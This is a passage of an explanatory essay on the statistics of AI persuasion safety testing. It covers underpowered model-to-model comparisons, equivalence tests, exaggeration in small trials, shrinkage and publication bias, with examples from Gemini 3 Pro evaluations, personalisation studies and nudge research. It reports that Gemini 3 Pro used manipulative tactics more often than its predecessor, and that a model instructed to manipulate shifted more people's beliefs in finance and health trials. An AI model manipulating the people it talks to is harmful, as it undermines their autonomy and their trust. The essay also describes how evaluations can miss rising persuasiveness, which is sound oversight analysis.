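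The first two columns of figures come from the larger study, which pooled participants from Britain, the United States and India. The last two are calculations for a trial with 80% power, assuming the older model had the rates in the first column.

With 210 people per model, the minimum detectable difference between the two models is larger than the model's advantage over the flashcards in the policy trials on every outcome. With 421 people per model, this is still true of three of the four outcomes. If Gemini 3 Pro had doubled its predecessor's advantage on petitions (a further odds ratio of 1.34), the trial would have had a 32% chance of detecting the improvement with 210 people per model and a 56% chance with 421.

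These figures may be somewhat pessimistic. An analysis that adjusted for first ratings or used the full opinion scale could have detected smaller differences. The models may also have beaten the flashcards by more in the smaller trial, since Google DeepMind later reported a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for belief change with Gemini 3 Pro. A larger advantage would explain how a trial of this size could find significant differences between each model and the flashcards on most measures, but it would not make a modest difference between the models easier to detect.

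### How to show that two models are about equal

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they are usually compatible with many other differences too, as the trial by Dalmiere and colleagues shows. They trained a model first on conspiracy websites, which overcame its tendency to refuse requests, and then on persuasive arguments. A third version also received preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of arguments where one had proved more persuasive. Participants read texts on ten political issues, and the researchers compared their average change in opinion.

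Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change by 0.076 on the study's scale. Preference optimisation added only 0.007 more (p = 0.81) and, according to the abstract, "provided no additional benefit". But with about 175 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.007 difference runs from about −0.05 to 0.06. Preference optimisation may have made the model slightly less persuasive, or it may have added more than three quarters as much as the previous step. Dalmiere and colleagues concede in their discussion that only an equivalence test or a similar method could support a claim of no benefit.

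In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a margin they fixed in advance, and look for evidence that it is smaller. In an ordinary test, they start by assuming that there is no difference and look for evidence against this. To test for equivalence, they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin's upper limit and the other to rule out a difference below its lower limit. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers may conclude that the difference lies within the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits between the two limits gives the same answer.

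Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used such a test to study whether knowing that a chatbot is an AI protects people from being persuaded by it. The EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people have this knowledge since 2 August 2026. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One arm saw no label, a second saw a prominent label stating that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw both the label and the instructions telling the chatbot to change their minds.

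Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set an equivalence margin of 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They calculated that about 500 people per arm would give them an 89% chance of demonstrating equivalence if labeling the chatbot as an AI had no effect. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies well inside the margin, so they could conclude that the label made little difference. The label may have failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every arm knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions had a clear effect in the same trial, cutting the shift to 6.3 points.

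A developer worried about danger needs only the upper of the two one-sided tests, since a new model that persuades less than the old one is not a concern. Suppose the Gemini 3 Pro trial had 210 people per model and 40% of each group signed the petition, for an odds ratio of 1. Only a lower rate for the new model would be more reassuring. Even so, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval would be about 1.4, so the trial would rule out only true ratios above that. With 421 people per model, the limit would be about 1.3. For flipped beliefs, where only 94 people per model might count, it would be 1.6.

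Ruling out smaller gains takes far more people. If two models are equally good at getting signatures, a trial needs about 1,550 participants per model for an 80% chance of excluding an odds ratio of 1.2, and about 5,700 per model to exclude 1.1. The study by Akbulut and colleagues comes close to the first figure. In its policy trials, the version of Gemini 3 Pro explicitly told to manipulate got 481 signers out of 1,193 people, and the version given only a goal to argue for got 462 out of 1,192. These counts give an odds ratio of 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.26. The difference isn't significant, but the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large advantage for the manipulative version on this outcome.

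Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to judge. Its maximum odds ratio in Google DeepMind's tests matched Gemini 3 Pro's, but that doesn't prove that nothing has changed. Without the number of participants or a confidence interval, outsiders can't calculate which differences the result excludes. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company more generally for publishing only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests.

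### Small gains can add up unseen

Missing one small increase in persuasiveness may do little harm, but a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one can miss a series of them.

A developer could release six models in a row, each with 1.3 times the previous model's odds of getting a signature. If the first persuades 40% of people to sign the petition, the second persuades 46% and the sixth persuades 71%, an almost fourfold increase in the odds (1.3⁵ = 3.7). With 210 people per model, each comparison between consecutive models has only about a one in four chance of reaching significance. If the five tests are independent, the developer has about a 23% chance of missing all five gains and reporting no significant difference each time. With 421 people per model, that chance falls to about 5%.

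A developer that detected one of the gains might still miss the trend. It would learn that one model had improved on its predecessor, but might attribute that result to chance if the next comparison found no significant difference. The trial would also probably overestimate the gain, since small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they detect.

Comparing each model with a fixed reference avoids the problem. In this example, a direct comparison between the first and sixth models would be almost certain to detect the difference, even with only 210 people per model. An unchanging baseline would also work, and Google DeepMind could use its existing flashcards. If it keeps the cards, topics and recruitment method the same in every round, the model's advantage over the cards will rise as the gains accumulate. Evaluators should then track that advantage and give very little weight to a non-significant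 difference from the previous model.

The rules for deciding when to run a new trial also matter. Under Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, staff compare a new version with the last one that was fully assessed, not just the one before it. This keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed between assessments. But the comparison uses features such as model size and scores on general benchmarks. The company may add lighter versions of its safety tests, but the framework doesn't require them. A model that became more persuasive without improving much on the benchmarks might therefore never trigger a new trial.

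### Do expert judgement and safety margins fill the gap?

Google DeepMind doesn't decide by significance tests alone. It can also draw on expert judgement, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. When judging whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached a critical level, it allowed a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, including the limits of its evaluations.

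The company can therefore reply that the decisive question is how far Gemini 3 Pro is from a dangerous level, not how it compares with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model's results were far from the alert threshold. If a model would have to be ten times as persuasive to cause severe harm, failing to notice that it has become 1.5 times as persuasive does no damage.

This reply is sound if the margin is wide enough. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily make the estimated odds ratio relative to the flashcards too low by a factor of 1.4. The margin has to cover that error, any improvement before the next assessment, and the difference between a panel study and the high-stakes settings the framework covers. A threshold at three times the measured odds ratio might leave enough room, but one at 1.5 times would not. Google DeepMind has published neither figure, so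 outsiders can't tell whether the margin is wide enough.

Expert judgement is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the experts relied partly on the same trial. Google DeepMind discounted Gemini 3 Pro's more frequent use of manipulative tactics because it saw no evidence that they worked. But only the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro could have provided that evidence, and it had little chance of detecting a modest improvement.

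The larger study only partly supports discounting the tactics. The petition figures suggest that telling the model to manipulate made little difference in the policy trials. But in the finance trials, Akbulut and colleagues found that the model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants, compared with 42% for the model given only a goal, a significant difference. In the health trials, it flipped the preferences of 55%, compared with 41%. Those arms had roughly 480 to 650 eligible people each, several times as many as the Gemini 3 Pro trial may have had for the same measures.

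Outside experts also tested Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the responses were overtly harmful. This is useful evidence about what the model will write, but it can't make up for a small persuasion trial, because the testers didn't measure how the responses affected readers.

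## How much do small trials exaggerate?

A trial that is too small to reliably detect a modest effect will still sometimes detect one. When it does, it nearly always makes the effect look much larger than it is, because only a large estimate can be statistically significant in a small trial.

In the earlier example, a developer compared a chatbot that moves opinion by 0.20 standard deviations with a successor that moves it by 0.25, a true difference of 0.05. With 200 people per arm and no use of first ratings, the standard error is 0.10, so an estimate must reach 0.196, almost four times the true difference, to be significant. The developer can therefore report a significant gain only if chance has pushed the estimate far above the true difference.

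In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe two kinds of error that follow from this. An error of magnitude is an overestimate of the effect's size. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. An error of sign is a significant estimate in the wrong direction, and its rate is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign.

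Both depend only on the true effect D divided by the standard error s. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, then:

chance of a significant result in the right direction = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)

chance of a significant result in the wrong direction = Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

In the example, D/s is 0.5, so the trial has a 7.2% chance of a significant result in the right direction and a 0.7% chance of one in the wrong direction. Its power is therefore 7.9%, and about 9% of significant results point the wrong way. Gelman and Carlin find the exaggeration ratio by simulating thousands of repeats of the trial and averaging the sizes of the significant estimates. Here the average is 0.24 standard deviations, which is 4.8 times the true effect.

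| People per arm | Standard error | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 20% | 2.3 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 71% | 1.2 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

Adjusting for first ratings also reduces exaggeration. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the trial with 200 people per arm has an exaggeration ratio of 2.9 instead of 4.8, and only 2% of its significant results have the wrong sign.

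How many participants a trial needs to avoid exaggeration depends on the size of the true effect. A trial with the same 200 people per arm would exaggerate only 1.4 times if the developer were testing whether the first chatbot persuades people at all, because the true effect would then be 0.20. As a rough guide, Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and errors of sign when it falls below 10%. At the conventional 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12.

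### Where does the true effect come from?

The calculation requires an assumed value for the true effect, which nobody knows. Using the trial's own estimate is circular, because an estimate from a small trial must be large to be statistically significant, and assuming a large effect makes the trial appear to have enough statistical power. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist on basing the assumed value on evidence from outside the trial.

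Gelman and Carlin apply this to a study which found that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. Polls had shown Barack Obama's support varying by only 7 points over the whole 2012 campaign, so they thought 2 points was a generous guess for the true difference. If that guess was right, the study had 6% power, its significant results would be 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign. Another study they examined claimed that attractive parents have more daughters. It estimated a difference of 8 points, but research on births suggested the difference was well below 1 point, and the study's sample of 2,972 was far too small to detect that.

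*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a critique of the method, points out that a sceptic can always assume a smaller true effect and conclude that a study exaggerates. This is a fair complaint, so an exaggeration ratio is only as good as the evidence for the assumed effect. The critique favours reporting the smallest estimate that could have been significant, which is 0.196 in the example and doesn't require assuming a true effect.

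It also warns against correcting a published estimate by dividing it by the exaggeration ratio. The ratio is an average over many imaginary trials, so dividing by it cuts the largest estimates too much and leaves those just above the significance threshold too high.

Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use these tools because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. The exaggeration comes from sorting estimates by significance. The average of all the estimates in the example, significant or not, would be very close to 0.05.

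### Does personalisation make AI more persuasive?

Research on personalisation offers a test of these ideas. A model that knows someone's age, politics or personality might tailor its arguments accordingly, and do so for millions of people at almost no cost. Small trials have suggested that personalisation works well, but a much larger set of experiments has found that it adds very little persuasive effect.

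*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total. Most of the studies tested whether people prefer messages matched to them, such as whether extraverts prefer an advertisement that ChatGPT wrote for extraverts. Of 33 such tests and comparisons, 30 pointed in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

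Only the last study compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each person's most distinctive trait. Participants rated how persuasive each one was and stated how much they would pay. In an analysis of only the first version each person saw, personalisation raised the amount people would pay for the trip by $117 (95% confidence interval roughly $5 to $230). For the sneakers, neither the ratings nor the prices differed significantly.

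In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in live debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They recruited 900 Americans for 600 debates. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the debates the opponent received six facts about them: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. Salvi and colleagues didn't calculate in advance how many people they needed to detect an effect.

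According to the abstract, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) compared with human opponents who had no such information. This figure combines the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of personalisation. Replacing the human raised the odds by 21.9%, and giving GPT-4 the six facts raised them by a further 48.7% (1.219 × 1.487 = 1.81). Neither effect is significant by itself.

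In an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues changed the p-value for the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information from 0.04 to 0.07. The earlier figure, which they attribute to a calculation error, had stood for more than two years, first in their working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), and then in the published article. The interval around the estimated 48.7% increase in odds runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. They now say that this comparison can't establish an advantage from personalisation, and they blame the small samples. Each arm had 150 debates, which gave the comparison 80% power only if personalisation raised the odds by about 84%.

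Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalising a model's arguments in their 2025 experiments with 76,977 British adults. In one, they added the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it to the model's instructions. In another, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, party and trust in AI. In the third, a second model used the same information to choose the most promising of 12 or 20 possible replies. On average across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive.

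The table puts the three sets of results on one scale. The results from Salvi and colleagues are converted with the formula for odds ratios, and those from Hackenburg and colleagues with an assumed standard deviation of 25 points.

| Trial and outcome | People compared | Effect of personalisation, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome, rating of the advertisement | 297 | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.53 |
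| Matz and colleagues, Rome, willingness to pay | 297 | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.47 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers, rating of the advertisement | 297 | 0.12 | −0.11 to 0.35 |
| Matz and colleagues, sneakers, willingness to pay | 297 | 0.17 | −0.06 to 0.40 |
| Salvi and colleagues, agreement after a debate | 300 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political opinion | Tens of thousands | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

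### How much of the gap is exaggeration?

Exaggeration could explain all of the gap between the debate trial's estimate of 0.22 standard deviations and the 0.02 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The standard error of the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal information is 0.12. If the true effect was 0.02, a trial this size had about a 5% chance of producing an estimate of 0.22 or higher, which is unlikely but well within ordinary bad luck. Such a trial would very rarely find a significant effect, and the significant estimates would average about 0.28 in size, roughly 16 times the truth. A third of them would show personalisation making GPT-4 less persuasive.

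Salvi and colleagues compared the style of GPT-4's debate arguments with and without personal information and found no meaningful difference. They suggest that GPT-4 used the information to choose which issues to raise. That is possible, but chance would also produce this pattern.

The true effect in the debates may still have been more than tiny. If it was 0.10 standard deviations, five times what Hackenburg and colleagues found, an estimate of 0.22 would also be unremarkable. The trial can't distinguish a tiny effect from one of that size.

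The advertising studies show exaggeration more directly, because Matz and colleagues tested the same iPhone advertisements twice, first on 120 people and then on 471. The effects of matching an advertisement to three of the personality traits were significant both times, but all three shrank:

| Trait | Effect with 120 people | Effect with 471 people | Observed ratio | Expected exaggeration ratio |
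|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last column shows how much a trial with the first study's precision should exaggerate if the second study's estimates are correct. The predicted and actual exaggeration match fairly well. The test is imperfect because two thirds of the people in the second study learned that an AI had written the advertisements, but Matz and colleagues found no significant sign that this mattered.

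Exaggeration probably can't explain all of the advertising results, however. The 297 people in the last study saw both the personalised and the generic versions, so each person's responses to the two can be compared, which is far more precise. With this method, the gain for the trip to Rome falls from $117 to $58, and the average effect across the four outcomes in the table falls from about 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. That suggests that chance accounts for roughly half of the larger estimates, although the effects may also shrink because people who see both versions try to keep their answers consistent. The remaining $58 gain has a p-value of 0.001, so it is hard to attribute to chance.

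The remaining disagreement may come from the task. Finding an advertisement appealing, or imagining a larger holiday budget, differs from changing one's mind about immigration. The personalisation also differed, since Matz and colleagues used personality, while Hackenburg and colleagues used political views, reasons and demographic facts. Akbulut and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreement to how researchers define and carry out personalisation.

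In an ordinary conversation, people reveal what they think as they talk, so even a model without a profile can adapt to them. Participants in the debates argued an assigned side, so GPT-4 could learn less about their real opinions from their messages, and the six background facts may have been more useful. GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT that wrote the advertisements may also have gained more from information about their audience than the newer models did, though no trial here tested that while holding everything else constant.

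Conversation alone is a weaker explanation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that personalisation might help more over several exchanges than in a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues then tested personalisation in conversations of up to ten turns and still found an effect of less than half a point.

Other trials have had mixed results. Noels and colleagues describe one in which people judged political advertisements more persuasive when they matched their personality, and another in which tailored messages from GPT-4 were not necessarily more effective than good generic ones. The best estimate is that personalisation has a small effect on political opinion, where the evidence is most precise. The effect in consumer advertising may well be larger, though probably smaller than the first estimates suggested.

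An exaggerated estimate can also mislead researchers planning the next trial. The 81.2% rise in odds converts to 0.33 standard deviations, the figure Dalmiere and colleagues borrowed as the target effect size for their own trial. Researchers who plan around an inflated effect will recruit too few people, and any significant results they get will be inflated too.

### Shrinking an estimate towards other evidence

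A reader can reduce exaggeration by combining a new estimate with what other trials have found, a method called shrinkage. The less precise the new trial is, the further its estimate moves towards the earlier evidence:

shrunken estimate = earlier average + w × (new estimate − earlier average)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the new trial's standard error, and τ is the typical distance between the true effect in one setting and the average across all settings. The formula assumes that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and that the earlier average is accurate.

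The debates gave an estimate of 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.12, while Hackenburg and colleagues found 0.02. If true effects typically differ between settings by 0.05, the debate estimate gets a weight of w = 0.05² ÷ (0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.15. Shrinking it towards 0.02 gives 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.05 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the original. The same estimate from a trial with 5,000 people per arm would shrink only to 0.19.

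This method adjusts each estimate according to its precision, unlike dividing by an exaggeration ratio. But the choice of τ is partly a judgment. A reader who thinks debates on assigned sides differ greatly from ordinary conversations might set τ at 0.10, which would double the shrunken estimate to 0.10.

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide a real jump in capability. If a new model is suddenly much more persuasive, older evidence is a poor guide to it, and this is when a safety team most needs an accurate estimate. The 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o was such a jump, although the versions were probably the same size and differed only in their later training. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted from the trend across models that training a model with 100 times as much computing power as the largest then available would add only 3.2 points, so few people would have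 expected a routine update to add more.

Suppose a developer expects an update to leave persuasiveness about the same, with true changes typically around 1 point in either direction. It runs a trial with 200 people per arm and estimates a gain of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.5. Shrinkage would reduce the estimate to 1.1 points and make a large gain look trivial. If the developer had allowed for typical changes of 3 points, the shrunken estimate would be 2.8. With 5,000 people per arm and a standard error of 0.3, the same 3.5-point estimate would shrink only to 3.2, even under the narrower expectation.

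This objection is serious enough that developers should publish both the original estimate and the shrunken one, along with the value of τ and the reasons for it. That value should reflect the jumps that have already happened. A large, surprising estimate from a small trial is a good reason to run a bigger trial before deciding that the first result was a fluke.

### Why the errors run in both directions

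The lack of precision that makes small trials exaggerate effects also makes them miss real ones. Developers therefore can't conclude that the risk is low just by treating every alarming result as an overestimate.

If 1,000 teams each compared the chatbot with its slightly more persuasive successor, using 200 people per arm, about 72 would find the successor significantly more persuasive, and their estimates of the gain would average 0.24. Those estimates would suggest that the successor more than doubled its predecessor's effect, when the true increase is 25%. About 7 teams would find the successor significantly less persuasive. The other 921 would find no significant difference and might be reassured. An outsider's conclusion would depend heavily on which of these teams published.

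Changing the significance threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the teams required a p-value below 0.005 to guard against false alarms, only about 1% of them would find a significant difference, and the exaggeration ratio would rise from 4.8 to 6.3. If they accepted p-values below 0.20 to miss fewer real effects, three quarters of them would still find no significant difference, and about 15% of the significant results would have the wrong sign. Only a smaller standard error reduces both kinds of error at once.

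## Which results never get published?

If 1,000 teams each compared a chatbot with its slightly more persuasive successor, their estimates would average close to the true gain of 0.05 standard deviations, but readers would see that average only if every team published. Suppose journals print every statistically significant gain and one in ten of the other results. With 200 people per arm, there would be about 72 papers with significant gains, averaging 0.24, and about 93 with other results, averaging 0.035. The average across all these papers would be about 0.125, two and a half times the true gain, even if every team reported its results honestly and correctly.

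Statisticians call this distortion publication bias. Some of the best measurements of it come from research on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a simpler letter or a well-timed reminder. Two government teams kept records of all their nudge trials, so researchers could compare the effects reported in journals with those from a nearly complete set of trials.

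### How results disappear

Researchers may never write up a trial that found no effect, and if they do, a journal may reject it. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. By July 2019 the units had run 165 trials, and 87% of them had not appeared in a working paper or an academic publication, although the units had internal reports on them.

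A published paper can also leave results out. DellaVigna and Linos examined 26 nudge trials from academic journals. Three had no significant main result, and two of those papers instead emphasised a significant result for a subgroup or a different outcome.

Teams can also choose their analysis after seeing the data, which in the invented trial on charging drivers could have decided whether the result was significant. A team that tries several analyses and reports the one with the best result isn't necessarily dishonest. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* that researchers who know the outcome can easily convince themselves that the analysis behind it was the most appropriate.

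Randomized trials may suffer less from selective reporting and publication than other research. In *Methods matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes found less of it in economics among randomized trials than among studies that use instrumental variables, a way of estimating causes without an experiment. They found no evidence that the problem was shrinking over time. But when DellaVigna and Linos took only the most significant result from each paper in the same data, they found an apparent shortage of experiments with results just short of statistical significance.

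### How to look for missing results

Reviewers usually start with a funnel plot, which shows each trial as a dot. The horizontal axis shows the trial's estimate and the vertical axis shows its standard error, with the most precise trials at the top. Small trials scatter more widely than large ones, so a complete set of trials of the same effect looks like an upside-down funnel. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

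Suppose teams with three different sample sizes all study the true gain of 0.05, and journals print only the significant gains:

| People per arm | Standard error | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

Egger's test checks for this pattern by fitting a line, with more weight on the precise trials:

published estimate = a + b × standard error

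If no results are missing and all the trials measure the same effect, the slope b should be close to zero. Here it is about 2.2. Some reviewers also treat the intercept a as the corrected effect, because the line predicts that value for a trial with no sampling error. In this example a is 0.015, well below the true 0.05, because the real relationship is a curve. Using the square of the standard error instead gives 0.055, which is much closer.

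Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the funnel's symmetry. The reviewer estimates how many trials on the high side have no counterpart on the low side, removes them, and recalculates the centre. The reviewer repeats these steps until the centre stops changing, then puts the removed trials back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each. If the centre is 0.10, a trial at 0.30 gets a partner at −0.10. Reviewers who use this method assume that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing trials are those with the lowest estimates, rather than those that failed to reach significance.

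A selection model describes how results are selected for publication. A simple version assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that non-significant results are published at some fixed fraction of the rate for significant ones. A computer then searches for the average effect, the spread of effects and the fraction that make the published estimates most likely. In the example with 1,000 teams, the fraction is one tenth, so each of the 93 non-significant papers represents ten trials, and counting each one ten times brings the average back to 0.05.

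These methods can mislead when the true effects differ between trials. DellaVigna and Linos found that in-person nudges had larger effects than emails and were tested on smaller samples. A funnel plot of such trials would lean to one side even if none were missing, and trim-and-fill would add trials that nobody ran. Researchers who expect a large effect may also recruit fewer people, which makes the plot lean the same way. Wide variation in true effects can also hide the gap left by missing trials, because it scatters the dots in every direction.

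When there are only a few trials, a funnel plot can look lopsided or balanced by chance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* found clear asymmetry with Egger's test (p < 0.001), but warned that such tests often have too little power to settle whether publication bias exists. Finding no asymmetry in a handful of AI trials would therefore be very weak evidence against publication bias.

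### What is left of the average nudge?

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. They reported moderate publication bias and calculated that the average could be as low as 0.08 if the bias were severe. They thought the funnel plot only partly supported severe bias and made little allowance for bias in the rest of their analysis.

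Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. The slope in Mertens and colleagues' Egger test was 2.10, which indicates severe publication bias by a published rule of thumb. If nudges did nothing and journals printed only significant positive results, the slope would be about 2.3. Maier and colleagues combined several selection models with regressions like Egger's, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. This lowered the average effect to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the adjusted average was 0.11.

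According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, Mertens and colleagues accepted in a published reply that publication bias affects the nudge literature. They also corrected about 50 of their effect sizes and removed some from a retracted study, though most of the changes were minor.

The title of the 2022 critique is easy to misread. Its main analysis did not settle whether the average effect was zero, because the data were about equally likely either way. The analysis of the most precise estimates favoured a nonzero average effect by about three to one. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argued that an average of such different interventions is meaningless. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues defended the average as the effect a policymaker should expect from a nudge picked at random. They also said that with hindsight they would have written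 "No Overall Evidence" in the title, because some nudges may well work.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) later challenged the correction itself. Of the published estimates, 91% are positive. The correction models assume that effects follow a bell curve, and a bell curve centred near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. If that is right, journals or researchers must have suppressed a great many failures. But the same data would appear if most nudges worked slightly, a few worked very well, and hardly any backfired. We can't tell from the published estimates which explanation is correct. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, Replication Index estimated an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

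The objection to the bell curve is sound, and the figure of 0.04 deserves much less confidence than its narrow interval suggests. But the figure of 0.37 doesn't replace it, because it leaves out every result in the wrong direction. A policymaker choosing a nudge doesn't know in advance whether its result will be one of those. The original 0.43 is probably too high, but statistical correction alone can't show by how much.

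### What the complete records showed

DellaVigna and Linos compared trials published in journals with trials that had not gone through selection for publication. After excluding trials that didn't fit the comparison, such as those with cash incentives, they had 126 trials from the nudge units, covering 23 million people. Their 26 journal trials covered about 505,000. All the trials measured whether people did something, such as getting vaccinated or enrolling in a savings plan.

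The average nudge raised the share of people who acted by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' records. The median trial arm had 484 people in the journals and 10,006 in the nudge units' records, so the journal trials could usually detect only large effects.

The journal papers also had fewer statistically insignificant results than expected. In nine papers, the most significant result was between 1.96 and 2.96 standard errors from zero, just above the threshold for significance. Only two had their most significant result just below it, between 0.96 and 1.96. The nudge units' trials showed no such jump at the threshold, and effects were no larger in their smaller trials.

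DellaVigna and Linos then fitted a selection model that used a mixture of two bell curves instead of one, so that many nudges could have small effects and a few could have large ones. They estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as other trials. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the journal trials from 8.7 points to 3.9, which accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two sets of trials.

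Differences between the nudges explain most of the remaining gap. For example, the academic trials more often used in-person contact and dealt with environmental choices, both of which tended to produce larger effects. When the model included such characteristics, selection explained 77% of the gap and the characteristics about 20%.

DellaVigna and Linos also simulated what journals would print under different conditions:

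| True effects taken from | Sample sizes taken from | Journals favour significant results? | Average published effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic trials | Academic trials | Yes | 7.3 |
| Academic trials | Nudge units | Yes | 6.3 |
| Academic trials | Academic trials | No | 3.8 |
| Nudge units | Academic trials | Yes | 3.4 |
| Nudge units | Nudge units | Yes | 2.4 |
| Nudge units | Academic trials | No | 1.4 |

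Small samples raise the average published effect only when journals favour significant results. Together, small samples and this selection would make the effect of the nudge units' work appear more than twice as large.

The two-thirds share has a standard error of 26 percentage points, so selection could explain anything from a small part of the gap to all of it. The estimated chance of publication, one tenth, is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.13. But the comparison doesn't depend entirely on a model, because the nudge units' 1.4 points come from trials that no journal had filtered.

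The published record seems to have misled experts too. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics and nudge practitioners to predict the nudge units' average effect. The median academic predicted 4.0 points, almost three times the true figure, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95. The practitioners had more experience of running trials and relied less on reading about them. Respondents volunteered through email lists and Twitter, so they may not be typical.

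### Developers have different incentives

Academics who study AI persuasion have similar reasons to prefer large effects. A paper in which a chatbot out-argues people will probably attract more attention than one in which it makes no difference. Some weak results are published, including the half-point effect of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but nobody outside the field's research groups knows how many are not. Researchers can't use the nudge figures to correct for the missing results, because journals may treat AI trials differently.

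A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive. It would prefer a small or non-significant effect, because a large one may mean delay and extra safeguards. Even accurate numbers could mislead if the company chose which of them to publish. Suppose a developer tests four versions of a chatbot in separate trials. Each version has a true effect of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.5. If the developer published only the lowest estimate, it would report 2.4 points on average. If it instead published the estimate for a version it had chosen to release for reasons unrelated to the trial results, that estimate would be right on average.

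Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, and its report plots the final version's persuasion results beside those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report doesn't give the number of versions in the trial or separate results for the earlier ones. Its text also omits which measures showed no significant advantage over the flashcards, how much more often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, and any number for the alert threshold.

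These omissions are not evidence of concealment. It makes sense to plot the final version because that is the one the public uses, and the report mentions the others. Google DeepMind also disclosed some unwelcome findings in the report, including the increase in manipulative tactics and the fact that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Outsiders still can't check whether the plotted result is typical of the versions tested. They also can't tell whether the company would have reacted to a larger effect, unless a threshold was published beforehand. Funnel plots and selection models are useless here because they require many trials with published estimates and standard errors.

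### Would registration help?

Researchers who preregister a trial record their planned outcomes, sample size and analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to drop an outcome or switch analyses unnoticed, but only if the plan is detailed and somebody compares it with the final report.

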